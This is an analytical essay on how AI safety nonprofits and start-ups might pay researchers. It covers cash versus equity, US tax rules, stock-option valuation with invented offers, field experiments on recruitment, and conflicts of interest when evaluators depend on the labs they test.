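A nonprofit can copy the timing of an equity grant without issuing shares. It could promise a new researcher $2.4 million over four years, paid in yearly installments of $600,000 as long as she still works there. If she left after two years, she would keep $1.2 million and lose the rest, much as she would with shares that vest over four years. The nonprofit could also pay bonuses for specific work, such as finishing a difficult evaluation on time, but they must not depend on what the evaluation finds.

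Paying the whole sum at the end would give a researcher a stronger reason to stay, but the nonprofit would owe tax on her pay above $1 million. A researcher who earns $394,500 and receives another $600,000 a year has total pay of $994,500, just below the threshold. If she instead received the full $2.4 million in the fourth year, her pay that year would be nearly $2.8 million, and the nonprofit would owe about $377,000 in tax. For 20 researchers, the tax would be about $7.5 million, which the nonprofit could avoid by paying in yearly installments.

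Deferred pay has a similar problem. US nonprofits can offer senior or highly paid staff a plan under section 457(b) of the tax code, which lets most of them put off income tax on up to $24,500 of their salary in 2026. A plan under section 457(f) has no such limit, but the employee must risk losing the money if she leaves early. Once that risk ends, she owes income tax on all of it, even if the nonprofit pays her later. The money also counts as pay at that point for the tax that the nonprofit owes on pay above $1 million. Until the nonprofit pays out, its creditors can claim the money.

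None of these arrangements reproduces the chance of a very large gain. A promise of $600,000 in cash is still worth $600,000 after four years, whatever the organization achieves. A nonprofit could link bonuses to an AI lab's share price, but its staff would profit from the success of a company they may have to judge. Altman's use of Y Combinator stock at OpenAI avoided most of this problem, and a nonprofit could do something similar by linking bonuses to a broad stock market index. That would expose staff to ordinary investment gains and losses, though the board would have to cap the bonuses to keep total pay reasonable.

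Many people value cash more than an equal amount of risky shares, and staff can spend it immediately. This advantage matters more when the rival employer is a young company than when it is Anthropic.

### What it would cost to match the equity

A nonprofit with 20 researchers would have to spend an extra $12 million a year to match $600,000 of annual equity per researcher in cash. Goodfellow's stock came to $600,000 in 2016. The table repeats the calculation for the recent averages at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much higher, using the middle of METR's range as the salary.

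| Equity matched per researcher, per year | Extra pay for 20 researchers | Total pay per researcher | Tax on pay above $1 million, for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $12 million | $994,500 | None |
| $830,000 (Anthropic's average) | $16.6 million | $1,224,500 | $0.9 million |
| $1,500,000 (OpenAI's average) | $30 million | $1,894,500 | $3.8 million |

Even the lowest of these sums is more than MIRI spent in total in any year from 2019 to 2023. METR has had larger grants. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a program that pools large donations. The grant would cover the extra $12 million a year for about 17 months, with nothing left for salaries, computing or rent. The laboratories can't make up the difference, because METR does not accept their money.

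A company can promise equity without having any cash. If the company fails, the shares become worthless, but it has not broken its promise to the staff. A nonprofit that promises 20 people $600,000 a year for four years may have to raise $48 million, and it would be unwise to make that promise before donors have committed funding for all four years.

The same $12 million a year could pay the salaries of about 30 more METR researchers at the middle of its range. Bonuses for everyone also go to people who would have stayed without them. If 15 of the 20 would have stayed anyway, the nonprofit pays $12 million to keep five, or $2.4 million a year for each. It could save most of this by paying bonuses only to those who have an offer from a laboratory. But colleagues would soon learn that they can get a raise by applying to Anthropic, and some of them would take the job.

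Matching for-profit pay makes the most sense for a few people whose departure would stop an important project. Doing this for three such researchers at $600,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, which a single large donor could cover.

### Whether richer donors could pay

Ben Stewart's prediction that philanthropic funding will grow, and nonprofit salaries with it, has become more plausible since Anthropic listed. At $83 a share, the company's outstanding staff options and RSUs covered stock worth $232.5 billion. If staff donated 0.1% of that, they would give about $230 million, enough to cover the annual $12 million for 19 years. Carol and Austin also expect the next wave of donations to come largely from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose equity draws researchers away from nonprofits.

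Carol doubted that more money would change how funders behave. She suspected that fear of supporting harmful or poor projects holds grantmakers back more than a lack of funds does, and that a larger fund would therefore not give faster or more generously. Austin said Manifund's own fundraising had stalled for weeks or months while each funder asked why another was not paying. Stewart thought this would ease once funders had more money than good projects could use, but admitted that money alone would not solve it.

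They disagreed about pay mainly for founders and executives. Austin asked whether someone who built a charity spending $100 million a year could legally draw a salary in proportion to its size. Stewart answered that reasonable pay should rise with the size of the charity, which fits the legal test of what similar work pays in similar circumstances. He thought it was an open question whether nonprofit founders should earn more than the low millions. He agreed that companies reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do, and wanted nonprofit funders to fix this.

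A nonprofit can legally match an ordinary researcher's $600,000 of equity with cash, bringing her pay to about $1 million, if its board can justify the amount. Donors could afford this if they chose to. Stewart's "harder hurdle" arises instead at the top of the pay scale, with early staff whose shares multiply in value. No board could promise a researcher $20 million on the chance that her work turns out to be important, and few donors would want it to.

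Austin's proposal comes closer. Large funders could offer prizes and pay for work after it has proved valuable, while investors supply money at the start. He meant this mainly to support new for-profits, but a nonprofit could also win a prize and pass part of it to the researchers who did the work, as long as each person's total pay stayed reasonable. Researchers would then have some chance of a large reward without owning shares. Unlike Anthropic's employees, who can look up the value of their shares on any trading day, they would have to trust a committee to recognize the value of their work years later.

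## What a safety company's shares are worth to a candidate

A young safety company can offer a researcher shares, which carry a small chance of a very large payment. A candidate who also has an offer from an AI lab needs to work out what that chance is worth to her.

### How to value a grant of options

If the company is sold or listed, her options are worth:

> percentage granted × fraction left after dilution × exit value reaching ordinary shareholders − strike cost

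The strike cost is what a candidate would pay to exercise all her options. If it exceeds the value of the shares at an exit, the options are worth zero. To get their expected value, she multiplies their value at each possible exit by that exit's probability and adds up the results.

The company can tell a candidate what it would cost to exercise her options and what percentage of the company she would own. That percentage should count shares that investors can claim later through contracts such as SAFEs. She has to guess the other factors that determine what her shares are worth.

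Candidates can easily overestimate what their shares would bring in a sale, because staff don't share in all of the exit value. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, while staff get ordinary ones. Preferred shares normally carry a liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If investors put $100 million into a company for a 40% stake and it later sells for $90 million, the investors take all $90 million and the staff get nothing.

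If the buyer pays $150 million, the investors can take either 40% of the price, which is $60 million, or their original $100 million. They take the $100 million, and the ordinary shareholders divide the other $50 million. A researcher with 0.25% of the whole company owns about 0.42% of the ordinary shares, so she gets about $208,000 before subtracting her strike cost, compared with $375,000 if she received 0.25% of the price. Above $250 million, the investors do better by converting their shares to ordinary ones, and the preference no longer affects her payout. If they had negotiated a preference of twice their money, it would affect her payout up to $500 million. These figures assume the company has no debt, because lenders get paid before any shareholder.

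### An invented offer

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory offers a researcher $400,000 a year in cash and $600,000 a year in equity. A safety company offers her $300,000 a year in cash and options on 0.5% of its shares, which vest over four years. She expects later investment rounds to dilute this to 0.25% before an exit. Exercising all the options would cost her $62,500, which implies that the company's shares are worth $12.5 million in total when she joins and that it is at a very early stage.

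| Exit value reaching ordinary shareholders | Probability | Her options' value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | 20% | $437,500 | $87,500 |
| $1 billion | 8% | $2,437,500 | $195,000 |
| $5 billion | 2% | $12,437,500 | $248,750 |

The options' expected value is about $531,000 over four years, compared with $2.4 million of laboratory equity. Nearly half of that $531,000 comes from a 2% chance of a $5 billion exit. If she lowers that chance to 1% and raises the chance that the options are worth nothing to 71%, their expected value falls by almost a quarter.

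The laboratory also pays her $400,000 more in cash over the four years. To match the laboratory's whole package, her options would have to be worth $2.8 million, which would require an exit of about $1.15 billion. By her estimates, the chance of an exit that large is only 2%, because the $1 billion exit falls just short.

She might instead be choosing between the safety company and a nonprofit that pays as well as METR. At the middle of METR's range, she would earn $378,000 more in salary over four years than at the safety company. The company's stock options have a higher expected value than that, and any of the three successful exits would leave her better off there, but she would have a 70% chance of ending up $378,000 worse off.

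These figures ignore tax and the wait for an exit. Greg Brockman's discount for Y Combinator stock, 20% for each of eight years, would reduce the options' expected value to about $89,000. Many companies also give departing staff only about three months to use their vested options, so if she left early, she might have to pay up to $62,500 for shares that she couldn't yet sell and that might turn out to be worthless.

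### The discount for risk

Most people would prefer a guaranteed $531,000 to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists measure this preference with a model of how much each extra dollar matters to someone. A common version, called constant relative risk aversion, uses a single number for how cautious people are and assumes that they feel the same about gambling a given fraction of their wealth however much they have.

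At a risk aversion of 2, a person's satisfaction with wealth *w* is −1/*w*. Someone with $500,000 would accept a coin flip that could win her another $500,000 only if the possible loss were less than about $167,000. Many people would be at least that cautious about risking a third of their savings.

Suppose the researcher has $500,000 apart from the options. She would have $500,000 if the company fails, and $937,500, about $2.94 million or about $12.94 million at the three successful exits. Weighted by their probabilities, these four outcomes give her the same average satisfaction, measured by −1/*w*, as a certain $609,000. The options' certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment she would value as highly as the gamble, is therefore about $109,000. That is about a fifth of their expected value and less than a third of the $378,000 she could earn in extra salary at METR.

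She would discount the options less if she were richer or less cautious. With $2 million of other wealth they would be worth about $215,000 to her. With $500,000 and a risk aversion of 1, they would be worth about $197,000.

A bigger grant does little for a cautious candidate. If the company gave her four times as many options, they would be worth only about $168,000 to her. No grant could be worth more than about $214,000 to her, however much a successful exit paid, because she would still have a 70% chance of getting nothing. This limit comes from the model and disappears at a risk aversion of 1. Even so, the company could probably do more for such a candidate by raising her salary than by enlarging her grant. An extra $50,000 a year would be worth more to her than all of the original options.

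The laboratory's shares are risky too, but much less so. Suppose her $2.4 million grant is equally likely to end up worth $1.2 million or $3.6 million. With the same savings and caution, she would value it at about $1.9 million. Risk reduces the value to her of the laboratory's equity by about a fifth, compared with about four-fifths for the safety company's.

### Changing the assumptions

In the table below, the strike cost rises in proportion to the grant. "Better odds" means a 40% chance of nothing, 30% of $200 million, 20% of $1 billion and 10% of $5 billion. The third column assumes $500,000 of other wealth and a risk aversion of 2.

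| Change | Expected value of the options | Value after the risk discount | Exit needed to match the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $531,000 | $109,000 | $1.15 billion |
| Dilution to 0.15% instead of 0.25% | $311,000 | $83,000 | $1.91 billion |
| Grant of 2%, diluted to 1% | $2.1 million | $168,000 | $305 million |
| Better odds | $1.9 million | $336,000 | $1.15 billion |
| Laboratory's shares double | $531,000 | $109,000 | $2.1 billion |
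| Laboratory's shares fall by half | $531,000 | $109,000 | $665 million |
| Laboratory's shares fall by 80% | $531,000 | $109,000 | $377 million |

Neither the larger grant nor the better odds brings the options' expected value up to $2.8 million. To get there by raising only the chance of a $5 billion exit, she would have to put it at about 20%, ten times her original estimate, and lower the chance that the options end up worthless by the same amount.

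A crash in the laboratory's shares would make the safety company's offer look better, but the shares would have to lose about 95% for the two packages to have the same expected value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*. A fall of that size would have left it worth about $53 billion.

Such a crash would probably hurt the safety company too. Its customers may be the same laboratories, and investors who lose money on AI are unlikely to pay high prices for AI safety companies. If all its possible exits halved in value, the options' expected value would fall to about $256,000. A candidate who worries that AI companies are overvalued therefore has a reason to want more cash, but only a weak reason to prefer the safety company's shares to the laboratory's.

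### What founders of start-ups have received

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) compares about 20 years of payments to founders backed by venture capital with what those founders would have earned in a safe salaried job. The average payment at exit was $5.8 million, but almost three-quarters of the founders got nothing and a few got more than a billion dollars. Those who got anything therefore averaged roughly $22 million, and the few very large payments raised that average.

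Founders also accept salaries below the market rate. Hall and Woodward calculated that, for someone with a risk aversion of 2, starting a company was worth only slightly more than staying in a safe job, even though the average payment to founders was in the millions.

The invented offer's 70% chance of nothing is close to this record, but its successful exits look generous. A founder who still owned 10% of the invented company at exit would receive an average of $22 million, nearly four times the average in the study. Inflation explains part of the difference. The 10% is also a guess, and a larger stake would widen the gap.

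The study covers founders of many kinds of company and ends long before the current AI boom, so safety companies could do much better. A researcher should still be wary of assuming they will, because most founders in the study got nothing even after persuading professional investors to back them.

### Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan

In January 2026, Marius Hobbhahn predicted in *The case for AGI safety products* that billion-dollar safety companies would probably emerge if AI did much of the economy's work. He compared AI safety with computer security, which he estimated at about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, though he thought AI safety's share could be much lower or higher. His examples of companies selling safety products were Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan.

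The next month, Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In September, Irregular, which tests how well models can hack in isolated environments, was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, though the round was not yet final. Gray Swan, a smaller company, raised $40 million in May to expand its product for businesses, as Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. A regional edition of Forbes put its valuation at $200 million in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

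OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the two companies reached no deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

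The table shows what the hypothetical researcher's options would be worth if she had joined each company very early, on the terms above, and the company had then sold for its reported valuation.

| Company | Price | Her options' value |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | $200 million | $437,500 |
| Irregular | $1.5 billion | $3.7 million |
| Goodfire, at its February valuation | $1.25 billion | $3.1 million |
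| Goodfire, at the price OpenAI explored | $5 billion | $12.4 million |

The candidate would have done better at Goodfire or Irregular than at the laboratory. A 0.25% stake is plausible at a company of this size. Globes reports that Irregular has 50 employees, and if they owned a tenth of the company in equal parts, each would have 0.2%.

These are paper values, however. A valuation usually comes from the price investors pay for preferred shares, which have protections that staff's shares lack. If Goodfire's investors have an ordinary liquidation preference and the company is later sold for $150 million, the investors in the February round alone could be entitled to the whole price. Staff also don't decide when they can sell, so an early Goodfire employee who wanted to accept $12.4 million would have needed others to agree.

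The three companies show that a safety company can become worth more than a billion dollars, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Hobbhahn named them as promising examples, and a company that closed after a year would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

Some good safety work may never produce an exit. Hobbhahn thinks that much of it could be profitable on a small scale but wouldn't grow fast enough to interest investors, and that it might suit a small consultancy. Options in a consultancy that nobody will buy are worth almost nothing, so a share of its yearly profits would make more sense. He also worries that laboratories are too small a market, and that a safety company may therefore end up building unrelated products for other businesses, or building training environments that laboratories buy to make their models more capable. Either change could lead to a large exit,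 but a researcher who joined to work on safety might not want to stay until then.

### Joining after the valuation has risen

A researcher who joins Goodfire or Irregular now will probably get a much smaller percentage of the company than the first few employees did, at a higher strike price. Suppose a company valued at $1.25 billion grants her options on 0.05% of its shares. The strike price is based on an appraisal of ordinary shares, which lack the protections investors get, so the appraiser values the company at $500 million. Exercising all her options would then cost her $250,000.

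If later rounds dilute her to 0.04% and the company sells for $5 billion, she makes $1.75 million, about $1 million less than the laboratory's package. She would need an exit of about $7.6 billion to match it. However, she is more likely to receive something than the company's first employees were, because the company has already survived its riskiest years.

Some researchers have left start-ups with much higher valuations than these. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion in July 2025, and it later sought funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion. In January 2026, two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, suggest that they may simply have preferred "the bird in hand". They were also reportedly in a dispute with the company, so pay may not have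 been the reason. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already left for Meta. Brockman had recorded Tulloch's worry about a pay cut in 2016.

Young companies can compete for researchers when their shares are valuable enough. Renbarger and Weber report that Cursor, which makes a coding app, was said to have recruited an intern with a $20 million package. Gray Swan would have to give away a tenth of the company to match that.

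### When the shares beat the laboratory's offer

A for-profit safety company can beat the laboratory's offer to a very early employee who gets a large grant and believes the company has good prospects. With the 2% grant and the better odds, the options have an expected value of about $7.5 million, well above the $2.8 million required. Such an employee is close to being a founding researcher, and few safety companies could offer a grant that large to more than a handful of people.

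Even then, a cautious researcher with $500,000 of other wealth would value the options at only about $550,000. If she had $10 million, she would value them at about $2.9 million, slightly more than she needs to match the laboratory's pay. Many researchers with that much money will have made it from laboratory shares. They can best afford to take the risk of a safety company's options, but they also least need the money and could most easily live on a nonprofit's salary.

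## Whether equity brings in more and better researchers

If the estimates above are right, a young safety company's stock options should change few researchers' decisions about where to work. But people don't choose jobs by expected value alone, and economists have studied how pay affects who applies for a job, who takes it and who stays. Equity could help a safety organization attract more researchers, attract different ones, or keep the ones it has for longer.

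When researchers stay longer, an organization needs to hire fewer of them to keep its size. For example, an organization with 20 researchers who stay three years on average must hire six or seven a year. If they stayed four years, it would need to hire only five.

### Able people who accept lower pay

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists who had done postdoctoral research. Many had several offers at once, so he could compare the offers that each person received. Comparing salaries between scientists would have been misleading, because the most able tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to do science. Stern found that jobs with more room for science, such as those that let people publish, paid less, even when he looked only at jobs outside universities.

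A safety nonprofit can offer the same kind of freedom. METR, which publishes its research, says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing "the most promising research directions". But Stern's biologists probably didn't turn down anything close to OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year in stock, so his study can't show how many AI researchers would accept a pay gap that large.

Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann studied a choice more like the one between a laboratory and a small safety organization. They followed more than 2,300 science and engineering PhD students from graduate school into their first jobs, according to Gies College of Business (2023). In *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?*, they argue that some talented people like working at start-ups and will accept less money to do so. Economists had often assumed that start-ups get weaker candidates because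 they pay less.

The graduates who joined start-ups were on average more able than those who joined established firms, judging by the ranking of their PhD programs. They valued autonomy and the chance to work on new technologies, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, and Roach told the Illinois News Bureau that some "simply don't want to be a small cog in a larger machine". Enough people wanted these jobs that start-ups could pick the best applicants.

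This weakens the case for equity, because a small nonprofit can offer autonomy too, and Anthropic, with more than 5,000 employees, may find it harder to do so. But start-ups commonly grant options, so some of the graduates may have accepted a lower salary partly in the hope of a payout. They were also choosing a first job, whereas a researcher who leaves a laboratory after two years may have to give up unvested shares worth more than her salary.

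### Who finds options attractive

Oyer and Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested three explanations for why companies grant options to employees well below the top ranks. They rejected the explanation that options make these employees work harder. An employee who owns a tiny fraction of a company gains very little from her own extra effort. The data fit the other two explanations, that options attract employees who are optimistic about the company and that they help to keep staff.

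*Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (Bergman and Jenter, 2007) found that companies grant options widely when their employees are likely to be too optimistic about the share price. The companies benefit because employees value the options at more than the cost of granting them.

In the invented offer, a candidate would have to believe the chance of a $5 billion exit was about 20%, rather than 2%, to value the safety company's package as highly as the laboratory's. If the company made the same offer to 100 people with similar savings and interest in the work, those who accepted would mostly be the ones with the highest estimates, and many of them would be wrong. Optimism may help someone sell a new product, but it has no obvious connection to skill at safety research and is an odd trait to select for in people who test models for danger.

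The case for equity is stronger for retaining researchers than for recruiting them. A nonprofit's yearly bonuses can also give staff a reason to stay, but options tend to gain value when the industry is doing well, which is when rivals raise their pay. If the share price falls below the strike price, an employee gives up very little by leaving. A large tender offer can also make staff rich enough to quit.

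### Two field experiments

No randomized experiment has tested whether offering equity helps AI safety organizations recruit researchers. The closest experiments on recruitment involved rural health work in Zambia and Uganda, and the results in the two countries were very different.

In 2010, Zambia's government created a new job for health workers who would visit households in remote areas. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group asked people whether they wanted to serve their community, while those in the other told them to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned future jobs such as nurse and clinical officer. The recruits then trained together for a year and all learned about the same career prospects. Because everyone now had the same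 incentives, any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. These applicants seemed to care slightly less about the community on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Local hiring panels gave the most weight to ability, and the recruits in both groups cared about the community equally.

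Over 18 months, the career recruits made 29% more household visits. In the areas they served, about 16% of young children were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere, though this estimate is less certain. The prospect of promotion seems to have attracted people even though, by 2019, only 5 of the 307 workers had applied for the training required to move up.

In Uganda, the development organization BRAC was recruiting women for a part-time job that combined health visits with selling goods such as soap and salt. The workers received no salary but kept a margin on what they sold. The economist Erika Deserranno arranged for BRAC to advertise the job in 315 communities with different but accurate earnings figures. Some leaflets gave the most that existing workers earned, about $59 a month. Others gave the average, about $9, or the minimum, about $2. The terms of the job were the same everywhere.

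Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, reports that the higher figures brought in more applicants but discouraged those who most wanted to help others, who also tended to stay longer and perform better. An earlier version in her thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015), reports that women who had never volunteered in health were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure as when they saw the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. When recruits were given a chance to donate privately to a public health charity, those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less.

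BRAC has since changed its recruitment to present the job more as volunteering and say less about the money, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

The table compares career posters with community posters in Zambia, and the highest advertised earnings with the lowest in Uganda.

| Outcome | Zambia, from Ashraf and colleagues | Uganda, from Deserranno and J-PAL |
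|---|---|---|
| Applicants | No clear difference in number | About three per vacancy instead of two |
| Schooling | Better exam results | No clear difference in education |
| Recruits' concern for others | Equal | Lower |
| Departures | Equal | About 33% within two years instead of 19% |
| Work done | 29% more household visits | Fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers |

### Why the results differ

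The adverts gave different impressions of the job. Zambia's posters offered promotion within the public health service, which would not put off someone who cared about patients. BRAC's workers could earn $59 a month only by selling a lot of goods. About 47% of the women who saw that figure thought the job was mainly about earning money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest figure. Deserranno expects pay to shape candidates' impressions in this way only when they know little about the job or the employer.

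Zambia's panels also interviewed nearly five people for each position, so they could pick the most able. Ashraf and colleagues explain that this also tends to select people who care about the work, because an able person can usually earn more elsewhere and is unlikely to apply unless she values what the job achieves. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so it had less chance to make up for the motivated women who didn't apply.

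Many of the Ugandan recruits who had seen the highest figure must have earned much less than they had hoped, and disappointment may explain some of the departures. It cannot easily explain all of the difference in departures, because that difference shrank by 40% when Deserranno accounted for how much recruits cared about others.

Recruiting people by talking about a $5 billion exit is similar to recruiting them with BRAC's most generous leaflet. The figure may be possible, but most staff who join because of it will be disappointed. If they are less interested in the work than other staff, they may also be the first to leave.

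### How far the experiments apply to AI researchers

Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere if candidates know that the work does good, if the people hiring can recognize ability, and if able people could earn more in other jobs. AI safety organizations clearly meet the condition about pay.

Suppose a nonprofit pays $400,000 a year and two researchers are considering it. Anna could earn $1 million at a laboratory, and Ben could earn $500,000. Other things being equal, Anna will choose the nonprofit only if working there is worth at least $600,000 a year to her, while for Ben it needs to be worth only $100,000. If the nonprofit raises its pay to $600,000, working there still has to be worth at least $400,000 a year to Anna. If a for-profit safety organization offered her a package she valued at $1 million, she might accept without caring about safety at all.

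A moderate raise should therefore attract more capable people who still care about the work, while matching the laboratories' pay would no longer screen out those who don't. Most young safety companies can't match that pay, so stock options are unlikely to fill them with people who are indifferent to safety, but are also unlikely to attract many people like Anna.

The laboratories also employ people to work on safety, which complicates the comparison with BRAC's and Zambia's recruits, who mostly had farming or small trade as their alternative. Anna might choose Anthropic because she thinks she can do more good there. If so, her decision is little evidence of how much she cares, and a safety organization couldn't win her over with equity.

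Recognizing ability may be harder too. An organization can test whether someone writes good code, but it can't as easily test whether they will notice a dangerous behavior that nobody has thought to look for.

Rural health work is very different from AI research. Just over half of the people qualified to apply in Zambia had no paid work, and neither experiment offered shares. Other studies of public service jobs also disagree. Ashraf and colleagues cite Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), who found that higher salaries attracted better-qualified candidates for government jobs, and that these candidates were no less public-spirited. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study in Sierra Leone by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered, but had "no good news" about recruitment. A safety organization shouldn't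 count on a gain like Zambia's, and the Dal Bó study suggests that cash might achieve it without equity.

### Recruiting without equity at METR

METR has grown without offering shares. It lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leadership, about twice as many as in its earliest advert. Some of its people came from AI laboratories, including its founder, Beth Barnes, and the economist Tom Cunningham, who both used to work at OpenAI.

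METR's growth disproves the strongest version of the equity argument, that a nonprofit cannot compete with the AI labs for capable people. But it doesn't show how many people turned METR down. METR is also unusually well known and pays unusually well for a nonprofit, and its salaries rose while it was growing. A smaller organization that pays half as much might find recruiting much harder.

A list of current staff doesn't show how long people stay, but comparing archived copies of the page would give a rough idea. Looking up where former staff went could also suggest why they left. If most went to frontier laboratories, pay would be one plausible reason, along with better access to models and computing power. A lack of equity would be an unlikely reason for moving to a university or another nonprofit.

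### People who don't already care about safety

Carol and Austin claim that companies can attract "different and arguably better talent". On this view, equity is most useful for recruiting capable people who have no particular commitment to AI safety. For example, a very good engineer who likes hard problems and wants to be rich may never apply to a nonprofit.

Austin also thinks equity is a better way to credit people for what they achieve. Without it, he argues, the field relies on reputation to track who made a project succeed, and this will break down if the field grows 100 times larger. Ben Stewart disagreed that pay in companies measures contribution well. He thought many senior engineers had contributed more than their chief executives and received far less. Equity pay also depends heavily on when someone joins. An equally able person who joined Anthropic a year after the mid-2025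 grants missed most of the fifteenfold gain on them.

The Ugandan experiment gives some support to Stewart's worry that people from outside the movement might choose badly when money and the mission conflict, since the recruits attracted by high earnings were less generous and left sooner. In Zambia, by contrast, the more ambitious recruits did more for their patients. But ambition didn't conflict with helping patients there, because the ministry chose people for further training on merit, which gave health workers who hoped for promotion good reason to do their jobs well.

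A safety company can't always rely on this. Hobbhahn feared that some companies would switch from monitoring tools to training environments for more capable models. Suppose a company could earn three times as much by doing so. Staff who joined because of safety would probably object, and some might resign, but those who joined for the equity would have reason to welcome the change. If most of the staff had joined for the equity, the company would lose an important source of resistance to the switch.

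The risk of hiring someone who doesn't care about the mission depends on how much influence they have. Someone can do excellent work keeping the servers running without caring what the company is for, but people who help decide what it sells need to care. A large company can hire differently for the two roles. This is harder in a very small company, where the first few employees often do both and also receive the largest equity grants.

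### How to count the hires that equity would change

An organization that is considering a for-profit form can collect better evidence on its own hiring than any of these studies provide. It should do this for at least a year before it decides:

1. Score all finalists on the same work test before making any offers. The organization can then see whether it is losing its best candidates or its weaker ones.
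2. Record each refusal, including where the candidate went, how much of the rival offer was cash and how much was equity, and her main reason for declining. Someone other than the hiring manager should ask, preferably after she has started her new job and no longer needs to be polite or to negotiate.
3. Offer more cash to good candidates who refuse because of pay. If they accept, the organization had a salary problem that it could solve without issuing shares.
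4. Show those who still refuse a realistic offer of equity in writing, with the percentage, the strike price, the likely dilution and the chance that the shares end up worthless. Ask whether they would have accepted it.
5. Ask the people who did join whether they would have joined a company, and subtract those who would not.

A hypothetical nonprofit makes 20 job offers in a year, and 12 people accept. Of the eight who refuse, three want a laboratory's computing power, one doesn't want to move, and four cite pay. Two of those four would have accepted a higher salary. Another says she would have accepted stock options, and the last wants shares she can sell soon, so options wouldn't have persuaded her. Equity was therefore needed to hire only one of the four. If one of the 12 who joined would have refused to work for a company, becoming for-profit would have produced no net gain in hires.

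If donors refused to fund the higher salaries, equity might also attract one or both of the candidates whom cash would have attracted, and the organization could reasonably count them as gains from equity. It should ask its donors first, since raising two salaries is much simpler than changing its legal form.

One year's acceptance rate will be unreliable because each organization makes so few offers. If 20 candidates each have a 60% chance of accepting, the number who accept will often differ from 12 by two or more through luck alone. A rise from 12 to 14 after an organization becomes for-profit therefore wouldn't show that equity made the difference. Several organizations could learn more by pooling their records anonymously.

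Records of refused offers also leave out people who never applied, and in Uganda much of the effect of advertised pay was on who applied. To reach some of these people, an organization could list the 20 laboratory researchers it would most like to hire and ask what would persuade them to move. Because it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical offer, the organization should count only those who then agree to an interview.

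## Conflicts from shares in the safety company itself

Suppose an evaluator uses stock options to hire a researcher whom cash would not have attracted. The value of her options depends partly on the laboratories she tests, because a laboratory may be the evaluator's customer, investor or potential buyer. Each laboratory also decides whether the evaluator has access to its unreleased models.

Testing companies often have several ties to the laboratories. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to find out how people might misuse their models. Link names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan also sits on OpenAI's board, according to an automated summary by PulseAugur.

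### What it costs to lose a customer

A hypothetical evaluator has revenue of $10 million a year, and investors value it at 20 times its revenue, or $200 million. One laboratory provides $4 million of that revenue. After the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the laboratory takes its business elsewhere. Revenue falls to $6 million, and at the same multiple the company's value falls by $80 million to $120 million. A researcher who holds 0.25% of the shares loses $200,000, and a founder who holds 20% loses $16 million.

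The loss would be much smaller if the laboratory paid only a twentieth of the company's revenue. It would be larger if the laboratory's departure also made investors less optimistic about growth, so that they valued the company at only 15 times revenue.

| What happens | Fall in the company's value | Researcher with 0.25% loses | Founder with 20% loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer paying 5% of revenue leaves | $10 million | $25,000 | $2 million |
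| A customer paying 40% leaves | $80 million | $200,000 | $16 million |
| A customer paying 40% leaves and the multiple falls to 15 | $110 million | $275,000 | $22 million |

Staff without shares could also lose money, because a company that loses 40% of its revenue may have to lay people off. A researcher on $300,000 a year who needed eight months to find another job would lose $200,000 in pay, as much as she would lose on the shares. For her, equity adds to an existing financial pressure. The founder's $16 million is far more than any ordinary salary, and founders usually make the final decision about what a company publishes.

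No one can know in advance whether a harsh report will make a customer leave. If the report raises the chance by 10 percentage points, its expected cost is $20,000 for the researcher and $1.6 million for the founder. Many researchers would accept a $20,000 paper loss, years before any exit, rather than suppress a finding.

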